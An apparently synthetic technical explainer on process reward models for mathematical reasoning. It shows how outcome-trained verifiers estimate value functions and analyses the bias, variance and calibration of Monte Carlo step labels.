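# Process rewards as value and advantage functions of an outcome reward

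## Reasoning as a sequence of decisions with one reward at the end

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before answering. This working, called a reasoning trace, is divided into steps, often one per line. A process reward model (PRM), also called a step verifier, is a second model that scores each step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to guide a search through possible next steps, or to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's higher-rewarded outputs more likely.

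The meaning of a step score depends on the labels used to train the verifier. A step verifier can learn to predict whether a person would mark a step correct or incorrect. Many step verifiers instead learn from final answers, where a step's label depends on whether solutions that continue from it end up right. The score then estimates what reinforcement learning calls the value function, which here is the probability that a particular model reaches the correct answer if it continues from that point. The change in this probability when the model adds a step is the step's advantage, and some researchers prefer to reward steps by this change.

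### One grade for a whole trace

A program can often check a final answer easily, but no comparable check exists for the reasoning that led to it. Models are therefore usually trained with an outcome reward, a single number R given at the end of the reasoning trace, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of a trace at around 500 tokens (word fragments) for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The credit assignment problem is to work out which parts of such a trace deserve credit or blame for the outcome.

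Common training methods more or less skip it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, describe the standard recipe: sample several responses to the same problem, subtract the group's average reward from each response's own reward, and apply the difference to every step of that response. Say a model makes five attempts and one succeeds. The average is 0.2, so every step of the successful attempt gets +0.8 and every step of the other four gets −0.2. A sound step in a failed attempt takes the same penalty as the mistake that sank it, and a pointless step in the successful attempt gets the same boost as the insight that solved the problem. (The literature calls this difference an advantage too, but it belongs to a whole response. From here on the word refers to single steps.)

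Yang and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, locate the first error in each failed trace, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. The figure is approximate because it relies on one model's judgement, but if it is roughly right, most failed traces contain at least fifty acceptable steps that outcome training makes less likely along with the bad one. If every attempt in a group fails, as can happen on hard problems, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. On a curated set of Olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups contained no success when training began.

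### Outcome verifiers and step verifiers

An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), learns to score a complete solution by whether its final answer is correct. The idea goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which used grade-school problems of two to eight steps. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score. For the models of 2021, this helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger. Solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were still marked correct, a weakness they acknowledged.

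Training a verifier this way shifts the credit assignment problem to the verifier, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. To do well on new solutions, an outcome verifier has to learn where incorrect solutions went wrong, but its training labels only mark them as incorrect. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information, whereas labels on each step show where the error is.

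The first step labels came from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues scaled this up to about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, with annotators marking each step positive, negative or neutral. Later groups automated the labelling with rollouts, which are sampled continuations from a partial solution to a final answer. This changed what a label measures.

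The name did not change with the labels, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "process reward model" for any model trained with a label per step, wherever the labels come from. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, prefer to separate reward models, which rate a step locally, from value models, which estimate future reward. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes looking backward at whether the steps so far are correct from looking forward to whether the path can still end correctly. Below, "step verifier" has Lambert's broad sense, so the term alone does not specify which of the two a score measures.

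### The decision process

What a forward-looking score estimates is easier to define precisely if we treat writing a solution as a series of decisions. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2022, treating the language model as a policy, a rule that gives probabilities for the next step given the problem and the steps so far. The rest of the set-up, in the notation used throughout, is as follows.

- The state s is a prefix: the problem plus all the steps so far.
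- The action a is the next step.
- The transition appends the step. From prefix s and step a, the next state is the longer prefix (s, a), with certainty.
- The reward is 0 until the trace ends and R at the end. A trace that reaches the length limit without an answer gets R = 0.
- There is no discount, so a correct answer is worth the same after ten steps as after a thousand.

The base policy π is the model that search or training is meant to improve, and the rollout policy μ is the model that writes the continuations. They may be the same model.

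Published versions differ in ways that rarely matter but can confuse readers. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) take single tokens as actions, while Besta and colleagues take whole reasoning steps. This is the same process divided differently, since the probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Lambert describes dropping the discount as normal practice for language models. Besta and colleagues allow a discount factor between 0.95 and 1, and they give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. If the factor is 1, a probability of success p becomes 2p − 1 on their scale, so 0.20 becomes −0.60.

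### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a prefix under μ is the probability of a correct final answer if μ continues from there:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid \text{start from } s, \text{ then follow } \mu).$$

Because R is either 0 or 1, this probability equals the expected reward, which is the textbook definition of value. The value of a finished trace is R, since there is nothing left to sample.

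The action value, or Q-value, concerns a prefix together with a particular next step. It is the probability of success after taking that step and then following μ:

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid \text{start from } s, \text{ take } a, \text{ then follow } \mu).$$

The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s).$$

A positive advantage means that the step raised μ's chance of success above what it was before the step.

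The superscript matters because a prefix has a value only under a particular policy. A strong solver may reach the correct answer nine times in ten from the same prefix that a weak solver hardly ever completes correctly.

Appending is deterministic, and this makes the bookkeeping much simpler. Taking step a from prefix s always leads to the single state (s, a), and everything after that is μ continuing from (s, a). That is exactly the situation in the definition of value, so

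$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = V^{\mu}\big((s,a)\big).$$

One function of prefixes therefore gives all three quantities. A model that estimates V from partial working needs no separate output for actions. Its output before a step estimates the value, its output after the step estimates the action value, and the second minus the first estimates the advantage.

The identity is exact for a mathematics solution written straight through, because the model writes all of the text itself. If a step instead calls a tool, such as a web search, the next state includes a result that isn't known in advance, and the action value is an average of V over the possible results. Zhang treats this uncertainty as one of the main differences between plain reasoning and agents that act in an environment, where the visible text may also leave out things that affect the outcome.

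Value and action value are also tied together by an average. Before μ picks its next step, its chance of success is the average of its chances after each possible step, weighted by how likely it is to take each one:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, Q^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Subtracting $V^{\mu}(s)$ from both sides shows that the advantages average to zero when steps are weighted by μ's own probabilities, as Song and colleagues show for tokens. If a different policy chooses the step and μ only finishes the solution, the average advantage can be positive or negative.

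### A worked example

Suppose the base policy also does the rollouts, so μ = π. Partway through a problem, the policy has a 0.20 chance of reaching the right answer. Its possible next steps fall into three groups: useful steps, such as setting up the right equation; restatements of the question; and arithmetic slips.

| Next step | Probability under π | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
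| Useful step | 0.18 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Restates the question | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.18 |

The value before the step equals the probability-weighted average of the values after it: 0.18 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.108 + 0.084 + 0.008 = 0.20. Each advantage is the value after the step minus 0.20. Weighted by their probabilities, the advantages are +0.072, 0 and −0.072, which sum to zero, as they must. The value after the slip is 0.02 rather than 0 because the policy occasionally corrects the error or reaches the right number by luck.

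Suppose, using the same figures, that only the final answer earns a reward, and that training subtracts a baseline of 0.20 from R and applies the result to the step. A trace with the useful step gets +0.80 when it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time, and −0.20 when it fails, for an average of +0.40. The same calculation gives 0 for the restatement and −0.18 for the slip. These averages equal the steps' advantages, so in the long run outcome training pushes each step in the right direction.

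But any single trace is a poor guide. The useful step gets a penalty four times in ten. Of the traces that succeed from this prefix, 54% went through the useful step, 42% through the restatement and 4% through the slip, so nearly half of the positive rewards go to a step that didn't help. A real trace repeats this over hundreds of steps, which all get the same number. Yang and colleagues argue that the noise can overwhelm the signal over traces of that length, while Zhang notes that giving every token the same credit is crude but works for shorter ones. A good estimate of the advantage would replace each step's scattered +0.80s and −0.20s with their average, but the direct way to get one is to sample many continuations from every prefix, which takes a lot of compute.

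The size of an advantage depends on the scale used to measure success. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) defines the Q-value as the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability used here. This change preserves the order of steps but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In log-odds, the useful step has an advantage of about +1.79 and the slip about −2.51, so the slip is now larger in magnitude, and the weighted average of the advantages is no longer zero. Advantages below are always differences of probabilities.

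Measured values can be far smaller than the invented ones. Yang and colleagues took 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and found the first mistake in a failed trace for each. The model succeeded 0.0726% of the time on average when it continued from just before the mistake, and 0.0713% when it continued from just after. They then gave the same model a reference solution and had it write a replacement for the mistaken step. Continuations from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time. The replacement therefore has an average advantage of about +1.5 percentage points, while the mistake has one of practically zero. The mistake's advantage is so close to zero because a step cannot lower the probability of success by more than the probability before it, and the model was almost certain to fail these problems anyway.

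## Why a verifier trained on final correctness learns a value function

Suppose we train an outcome verifier to predict whether solutions end in the right answer, and then show it only the first half of a new solution. Its score estimates the value of that prefix, even though nobody has marked the prefix as good or bad. This is because the best prediction of any 0/1 outcome is the probability that it will be 1.

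### The derivation

Let f(s) be the verifier's score for prefix s, and let p be the probability that a training trace passing through s ends correctly. If training minimises the squared error between f and R, the average loss at s is

$$p\,(1-f)^2 + (1-p)\,f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on f, so the loss is smallest at f = p. Cross-entropy, the other common choice, has the average loss −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f). Its derivative, −p/f + (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero only at f = p. Either way, the best possible score is

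$$f^{*}(s) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid s).$$

If the policy μ wrote every continuation in the training data, the right-hand side is the definition of $V^{\mu}(s)$.

The prefix in the worked example above had a value of 0.20. Scoring it 0.20 gives an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a score of 0 and 0.25 for a score of 0.5. Even a perfect verifier has a sizeable loss, because the outcome is uncertain. The choice of loss matters in principle. Absolute error, for instance, is smallest at a score of 0 whenever p is below one half, so a verifier trained on it would not learn the probability. The two usual losses are squared error and cross-entropy, and Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing the first with the second had a negligible effect.

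The result assumes enough data, a model flexible enough to represent the value function, training that finds it, and labels from the policy's own continuations. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* proves the result for a finite sample, where the best score for a prefix is the share of sampled traces through it that ended correctly. Enough data is hard to get, because almost every long prefix occurs exactly once in a training set. Its share is then 0 or 1, and a verifier that fits the sample perfectly has only memorised outcomes. To learn useful probabilities, the model has to give similar scores to similar prefixes, some of which led to success and some to failure. Training therefore has to stop before the model memorises the outcomes, and Cobbe and colleagues gave their verifier a single pass over the data.

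### Three training targets

The easiest target to obtain for a prefix is the outcome of the trace it came from. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict after every token of a solution whether the final answer would be correct, and they noted that it could be viewed as a token-level value function. They also trained a version that made one prediction at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up ahead, while the single-prediction verifier soon showed signs of overfitting. Dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, brought the two to a similar level. In a few hand-picked examples, the token-level scores started out uncertain and became more certain as the solution went on. A value function should behave this way, since it starts at the solver's success rate on the problem and ends at 0 or 1.

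If an outcome verifier is trained on every prefix of a solution, its score partway through is a value estimate. The derivation doesn't cover a verifier trained to make only one prediction, at the end of the solution. That verifier's training data contain no partial solutions, so its score for half a solution could be anything.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* applied this in 2023 to a search that kept the partial solutions with the highest predicted values and extended them. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 20 sampled paths, the search solved 69.0% of grade-school problems, compared with 65.5% when an outcome verifier chose from 20 finished solutions. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, the search solved 78.7% and the outcome verifier's choices solved 65.3%. Both gaps narrowed with 100 paths.

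The Game of 24 is also a good test of whether the scores reflect a step's chance of leading to the answer, because a step can be valid arithmetic and still leave numbers that cannot make 24. Labels for logical correctness agreed with labels for "correct and leading to the answer" on only 56.9% of the game's steps. A verifier trained on logical correctness failed to guide the search, while the outcome-trained verifier succeeded and eventually matched one trained on the second kind of label. On the grade-school problems, where the two kinds of label agreed on 98.6% of steps, outcome training had no advantage over training on logical correctness.

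*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also labels every step with the outcome of its trace, but uses the labels to train a model to judge whether each step is correct. For that purpose the labels are often wrong, because a failed trace usually begins with sound steps, so *FreePRM* adds a third "buffer" output to absorb the errors. As a sample of a step's value, the same label is unbiased, though it has variance, because even a sound step in a failed trace did lead to failure that time.

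The main drawback of this target is its variance. A single outcome has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at our example prefix (a standard deviation of 0.40). All prefixes in a trace also share the same outcome, so a fifty-step trace gives fifty labels but only one independent outcome.

The second option is to sample fresh rollouts from each prefix and label the prefix with the share that succeed. With N rollouts the variance falls to p(1 − p)/N, so eight rollouts reduce the standard deviation at the example prefix from 0.40 to 0.14. The rollout policy can also differ from the policy that wrote the prefix, which the first method doesn't allow. However, this option takes more compute. Eight rollouts from each step of a twenty-step solution come to 160 continuations, whereas the first method gets its twenty labels from an existing trace.

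Temporal-difference learning, the third option, uses the verifier's own prediction for the next prefix as the target for the current one. Only the last prefix of a trace gets the actual outcome:

$$\text{target}(s_t) = \begin{cases} f(s_{t+1}) & \text{if the trace continues,} \\ R & \text{if it ends.} \end{cases}$$

This works because the value of a prefix is the average of the values after its possible next steps. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) applies the idea to a language model's own responses, minimising the squared difference between each prediction and its target. Training should hold the target fixed while it updates the prediction. If it adjusts both, minimising the loss also pushes the values after different next steps closer together, so the minimum is no longer the true value.

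In the worked example, the next prefix has a value of 0.60, 0.20 or 0.02, with probabilities 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40. If the verifier already predicts these values correctly, the targets average 0.20, which is the correct value for the earlier prefix, and their variance is about 0.042, roughly a quarter of the variance of raw outcomes. But errors in later scores carry back to earlier ones. If the verifier wrongly gives the arithmetic slip 0.30 instead of 0.02, the targets for the earlier prefix average 0.31, and more data does not fix this until the later score improves. In the simplest setting, with a separate table entry for every state, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that the method converges to the policy's true value, given suitable step sizes and unlimited data. A neural network that shares parameters across prefixes has no such general guarantee.

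| Target for a prefix | Bias as an estimate of value | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of its own trace | None, for the policy that wrote the trace | p(1 − p), shared along the trace | No sampling beyond the trace |
| Average of N fresh rollouts | None, for the rollout policy | p(1 − p)/N | N continuations per prefix |
| Predicted value of the next prefix | Errors in later predictions carry over | Lower than a single outcome once predictions are good | No extra sampling, but repeated scoring |

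One compromise between the rows is the n-step target, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a middle ground. It comes from the prediction n steps ahead. A larger n reduces bias but increases variance, and once n reaches the end of the trace, the target is just the outcome.

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains step verifiers with targets from one to three steps ahead. It reports gains of up to 6.6% when the verifier picks among finished solutions and up to 23.7% in tree search. I would not read the verifier's scores as success probabilities, because the training target adds a reward that depends on correctness and length, then clips the total to lie between 0 and 1. The reward for a correct step is at least 1 before clipping, so the one-step formula gives every such step a target of exactly 1, whatever the chance of finishing the problem.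 The scores also change more smoothly from step to step, with an average temporal-difference error of 0.174 against 0.281 for a conventional step verifier, but smoothness is weak evidence of accuracy. A true value function jumps when a step largely determines whether the solution will succeed, and a verifier that gave every unfinished prefix the same score would be perfectly smooth until the end.

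### Traces from several policies

Training sets often combine solutions from several models, or from several checkpoints of one model. The derivation still holds, but the probability it delivers now belongs to the blend. Suppose policy $\mu_i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the traces for a problem and writes prefix s with probability $d_i(s)$. Then

$$f^{*}(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)\, V^{\mu_i}(s)}{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)}.$$

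Each policy's value is weighted by the probability that the prefix came from that policy. Suppose a strong and a weak solver each supply half the traces, and from a certain prefix the strong one succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 30%. If the strong solver writes this prefix with probability 0.02 and the weak one with probability 0.08, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the best score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42.

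Suppose a second prefix has the same two values, 0.90 and 0.30, but is worded more like the strong solver's text, so that the two probabilities swap. Its best score is 0.78. Neither solver is more likely to complete this prefix correctly than the first, but the score is higher because the wording is evidence that the strong solver will write the rest. A search guided by this verifier would therefore favour text that resembles the strong solver's, even if the weak solver has to finish it.

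The blended score is still strictly a value function, for a policy that picks one of the solvers at random at the start and lets it write the whole solution. But nobody plans to use that policy. Sampling settings raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Cobbe and colleagues sampled their training solutions at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), so their verifier estimates the chance of success at that temperature, not when the model always takes its most likely token.

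One remedy is to condition the value model on the policy it evaluates. *$V_0$* (2026) trains a single model across about 247 checkpoints for each architecture, using success rates from ten rollouts as targets. The model predicts a policy's chance of solving a problem from examples of that policy's behaviour. It predicts only before the first solution step, so it doesn't yet replace a step verifier.

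Another remedy is to weight each choice in the data by the ratio of its probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the policy that made it. *Bellman Calibration for $V$-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects value estimates this way in simulated problems with three possible actions. Long reasoning traces are much harder, because an outcome label requires the product of the ratios over all the remaining steps. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000, so a few traces can outweigh all the others. A temporal-difference target requires only the ratio for the next step, which is one more reason to accept its bias.

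### Rebalancing, filtering and unfamiliar prefixes

Developers often balance successes and failures before training, and this changes the probabilities too. If they keep every successful trace but only a fraction k of the failed ones, the best score becomes

$$f^{*}(s) = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}.$$

With k = 1/4, a true value of 0.20 becomes a score of 0.50. If k is the same everywhere, prefixes keep their order and the distortion is easy to undo, because it multiplies every prefix's odds of success by 1/k. If developers balance each problem separately, k differs between problems, so scores can still rank prefixes within a problem but not across problems.

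Filtering can do more damage. A common filter drops problems on which all sampled attempts had the same result. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, and the average success rate in the groups that survive the filter is about 13%. A verifier trained on the surviving data would overestimate the policy's chance of solving very hard problems.

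The derivation gives no guarantee for prefixes unlike anything in the training data. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length, and that during reinforcement learning a policy's output moves steadily further from the text its reward model was trained on. Search causes a similar problem without any further training, because it selects solutions with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. When Cobbe and colleagues let their verifier choose among more and more solutions, accuracy rose until there were about 400 to choose from, then fell. They attributed the fall to solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly.

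The design of the value model affects how badly it extrapolates. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a conventional value model with a "generative critic" on the training problems, easier and harder mathematics, and science questions. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on the training distribution and less than half the conventional model's on problems from AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students.

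### Measured calibration

If step scores are success probabilities, about 70% of continuations from prefixes that score 0.7 should succeed. A verifier with this property is calibrated. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested calibration for six solvers by sampling eight continuations from each prefix and comparing the success rate with the score. One of their four measures, expected calibration error, groups prefixes by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual success rate across the groups. A value of zero means the scores match the success rates in every group.

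The verifier they studied most, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was mostly too optimistic. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its calibration error ranged from 0.10 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.28 for the weakest solver, Llama-3.2-1B. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. An error of 0.51 means the scores were off by about half the scale on average.

This follows partly from the mixture formula. The verifier's only information about the solver is the text, so it gives a prefix the same score whether the solver is weak or strong, even when their chances of success differ greatly. It also follows partly from the training labels, which Park and colleagues describe as filtered for consensus between human and automated sources, so this verifier's scores were never pure estimates of success.

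A comparison with Math-Shepherd, an older verifier trained on rollouts, supports the second explanation. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, measured both verifiers on the same six solvers and two problem sets. Math-Shepherd had the lower calibration error in all twelve cases. With Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 its error was only 0.03, against 0.17 for the Qwen verifier. But it reached 0.34 with Llama-3.2-1B on the same problems, and between 0.22 and 0.53 on AIME. Training on rollouts seems to bring scores closer to success probabilities, at least near the conditions of training, without making them portable to any solver or difficulty. (The two studies report different errors for the same verifier and solver, so their figures are only comparable within each study.)

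How much calibration matters depends on how the verifier is used. A poorly calibrated verifier can still rank solutions well, because ranking needs only the right order. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen verifier picked better solutions than Math-Shepherd for five of the six solvers on MATH500. Conversely, a verifier that always returned the overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between solutions.

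Using a verifier's score as a probability is risky unless the score has been checked against actual success rates. Park and colleagues used scores to decide how many solutions to sample, aiming for a 99% chance of at least one success with a cap of 64 samples. The raw scores were so high that the rule drew only about one sample per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B stayed at 23% accuracy, where 64 samples would have given 48%. After they fine-tuned the verifier on measured success rates, the rule used 64% of the full budget and accuracy reached 46%. The test somewhat disadvantaged the raw verifier, because the rule scored the problem alone, before any solution steps existed.

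### Reward models and value functions

Textbooks usually distinguish reward models from value functions, despite the connection derived above. Lambert distinguishes them by where their training targets come from. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, with the outcome copied to every token. A value function in reinforcement learning learns from the current policy's attempts, so its targets change as the policy does. Developers also use reward models to score or select solutions, and value functions as a baseline for calculating how much better than expected an attempt turned out.

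I think a verifier trained on outcomes differs from a value function in how it is maintained and used, and hardly in what it learns. Suppose the labelled solutions all come from the base policy π, and correctness at the end is the only reward. Both models then have the same target for every prefix, $V^{\pi}(s)$. The verifier typically uses cross-entropy and the value function squared error, but both losses lead to the same probability. Lambert acknowledges that dropping the discount brings the two closer.

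The estimates of the outcome verifier and the value function diverge once training changes π. If the improved policy correctly completes our example prefix 60% of the time, a value function that keeps learning will move from 0.20 towards 0.60. The verifier will stay at 0.20, which is still correct for the old policy. Retraining the verifier on solutions from the new policy would close the gap, and a frozen value function would become outdated in the same way.

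A verifier trained on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect doesn't learn a value function. Fresh data from the policy doesn't change this, because the labels don't depend on how the solution ended.

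## How rollouts produce step labels, and how noisy the labels are

Fresh rollouts can estimate a prefix's value under any policy, but they take a lot of compute, so many developers run only about eight per prefix. With many prefixes, eight rollouts each can be enough to train a useful verifier, but that is far too few to measure what a typical step contributes.

### From solutions to step labels

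The standard method is Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates a probability by random sampling. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured it as follows.

1. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). About 170,000 and 270,000 solutions remained after the removal of duplicates.
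2. A simple rule cut each solution into steps.
3. From the end of each step, LLemma-7B, a mathematics model acting as the rollout policy μ, wrote N = 8 continuations to a final answer.
4. A program compared the eight answers with the known correct one.
5. The eight results became the label for that step, and the verifier learned to predict the labels with a cross-entropy loss.

According to *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025), solutions in this dataset average six to seven steps, which implies more than 20 million rollouts. Because LLemma-7B wrote the continuations, the labels reflect its chance of correctly finishing solutions that other models had started.

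There are two common ways to turn N results into one label. If $R_j$ is 1 when rollout j from prefix s reaches the correct answer and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}}(s) = \max_{j} R_j .$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn them as a choice between two special tokens.

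They then used the step scores as rewards in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with rewards from an outcome verifier reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so a little over a third of each gain came from using step scores instead of outcome rewards. These accuracies are now out of date. Two years later, *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a model of the same size that scored 95.6% on GSM8K and 83.6% on MATH without a verifier.

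### Hard and soft labels estimate different quantities

The average soft label is the value $V^{\mu}(s)$, whatever the number of rollouts. The average hard label is something else. Each rollout fails with probability 1 − V, and all N fail with probability (1 − V)^N if they are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{y}_{\text{hard}}(s)\big] = 1 - \big(1 - V^{\mu}(s)\big)^{N}.$$

This is the success rate of a best-of-N policy, which samples N continuations from the prefix and keeps a correct one if there is any. A verifier trained on hard labels therefore still learns a value function, but for a policy much stronger than μ, one with a perfect selector at the end. (Some researchers choose this policy deliberately as a prover policy, a rollout policy picked to measure progress.)

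| Value V | Average soft label | Average hard label, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

More rollouts make a soft label a more accurate estimate of V, but they don't do the same for a hard label because they change the quantity it estimates. With enough rollouts, every prefix from which μ has any chance of reaching a correct answer gets a hard label of 1.

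The difference matters most for changes in value. In the worked example, the prefix had a value of 0.20. From there, the useful step raised the value to 0.60, while the arithmetic slip lowered it to 0.02. With N = 8, the average hard label is 0.83 for the prefix, 0.999 after the useful step and 0.15 after the slip. The useful step therefore changes the average hard label by +0.17, compared with +0.40 for the value, and the slip changes it by −0.68, compared with −0.18. Hard labels change a lot when a step nearly ruins a solution, but barely change when a step improves one that already has a fair chance.

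Wang and colleagues compared rollout labels with their own marking of 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter rollout policy, hard labels agreed with the marking 86% of the time at N = 4, and agreement fell as N increased further. They attributed the drop to false positives, which is consistent with the formula, since each extra rollout makes a wrong step that μ can occasionally repair more likely to get a 1. Soft labels moved closer to the human marking as N grew. With only 160 steps, the standard error on 86% is almost three percentage points, so the 85% they report for a 13-billion-parameter policy is not meaningfully different.

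Rollout policies that were larger or trained on more data produced labels closer to the human ones. Labels got markedly worse when the policy's training data left out the questions being labelled. Some of the measured label quality therefore came from training on those questions and might not carry over to new ones.

Wang and colleagues still found no substantial difference in performance between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels. This is less surprising given that the average hard label always rises with V, so both kinds of label rank prefixes in the same order on average. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which also ranks solutions the same way with either kind of label if the verifier has learned its target perfectly.

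The choice between soft and hard labels can matter more when the verifier has to classify single steps. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on both kinds of label and tested how accurately they classified steps as correct or incorrect in a small set of MATH problems. Training on soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy, training on hard labels gave 63.3%, and training on preferences between pairs of steps gave 64.2%.

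Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) took a middle way in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. They trained a verifier to predict how many of K rollouts would succeed, then scored a step by the predicted probability of at least C successes. Setting C = 1 gives the hard label's target, and a higher C requires more evidence. With eight rollouts and C = 4, the target is 0.005 for a prefix with a value of 0.10 and 0.64 for a prefix with a value of 0.50. The hard label's target for the first prefix is 0.57.

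### How many rollouts a reliable label takes

The standard error of a soft label is √(V(1 − V)/N), the square root of the variance given earlier. It is 0.18 when V = 0.5 and N = 8, so a prefix that μ completes correctly half the time will often get a label of 0.25 or 0.75.

Estimating a step's advantage is harder, because it is the difference between two such labels and includes the errors of both. If the two estimates are independent and both values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.18 = 0.25. Suppose a good step raises the value from 0.50 to 0.55. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the estimated change is positive slightly less than half the time, zero about 19% of the time, and negative about 33% of the time.

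To measure a change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025, so that the change is twice the error, we need

$$N = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.025^2} = 800$$

rollouts per prefix. A twenty-step solution would then take about 16,000, a hundred times as many as with N = 8. The standard error falls only with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times the rollouts.

Errors in neighbouring steps are also correlated, because the label after one step is the label before the next. If lucky rollouts give a prefix a label of 0.75 when that is too high, the step leading to it looks better than it is and the following step looks worse. Adding up the estimated advantages along a solution cancels these errors, but rewarding the steps individually doesn't.

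A trained verifier needs far fewer rollouts per prefix than this calculation suggests, because it learns from many labels together. The sampling error in soft labels is zero on average, and a model that gives similar scores to similar prefixes averages much of it out. Jiao and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for training a verifier instead of using the raw rollout results as rewards. With a fixed number of rollouts, it can therefore be better to label many prefixes roughly than a few precisely. However, averaging only recovers the mean of the labels, which for hard labels is the best-of-N success rate rather than V, and more training data doesn't change that.

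Hard labels also have sampling noise, concentrated at low values of V. With N = 8, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when V is about 0.08. On difficult problems, many sound prefixes have values near this, so their labels depend largely on chance.

### Searching for the first error

Labeling fewer prefixes reduces the number of rollouts needed. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues, does this by using binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It samples k = 8 rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all eight fail, it searches the first half. For a solution divided into 16 steps, this takes about four rounds, or 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for testing every step. For M steps, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM.

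Binary search is vulnerable to label noise because each decision to go left or right depends on a hard label. When the midpoint is sound but has a value of 0.10, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. The search then moves into a half that contains no error, and later rounds stay there. At a value of 0.30, all eight fail about 6% of the time.

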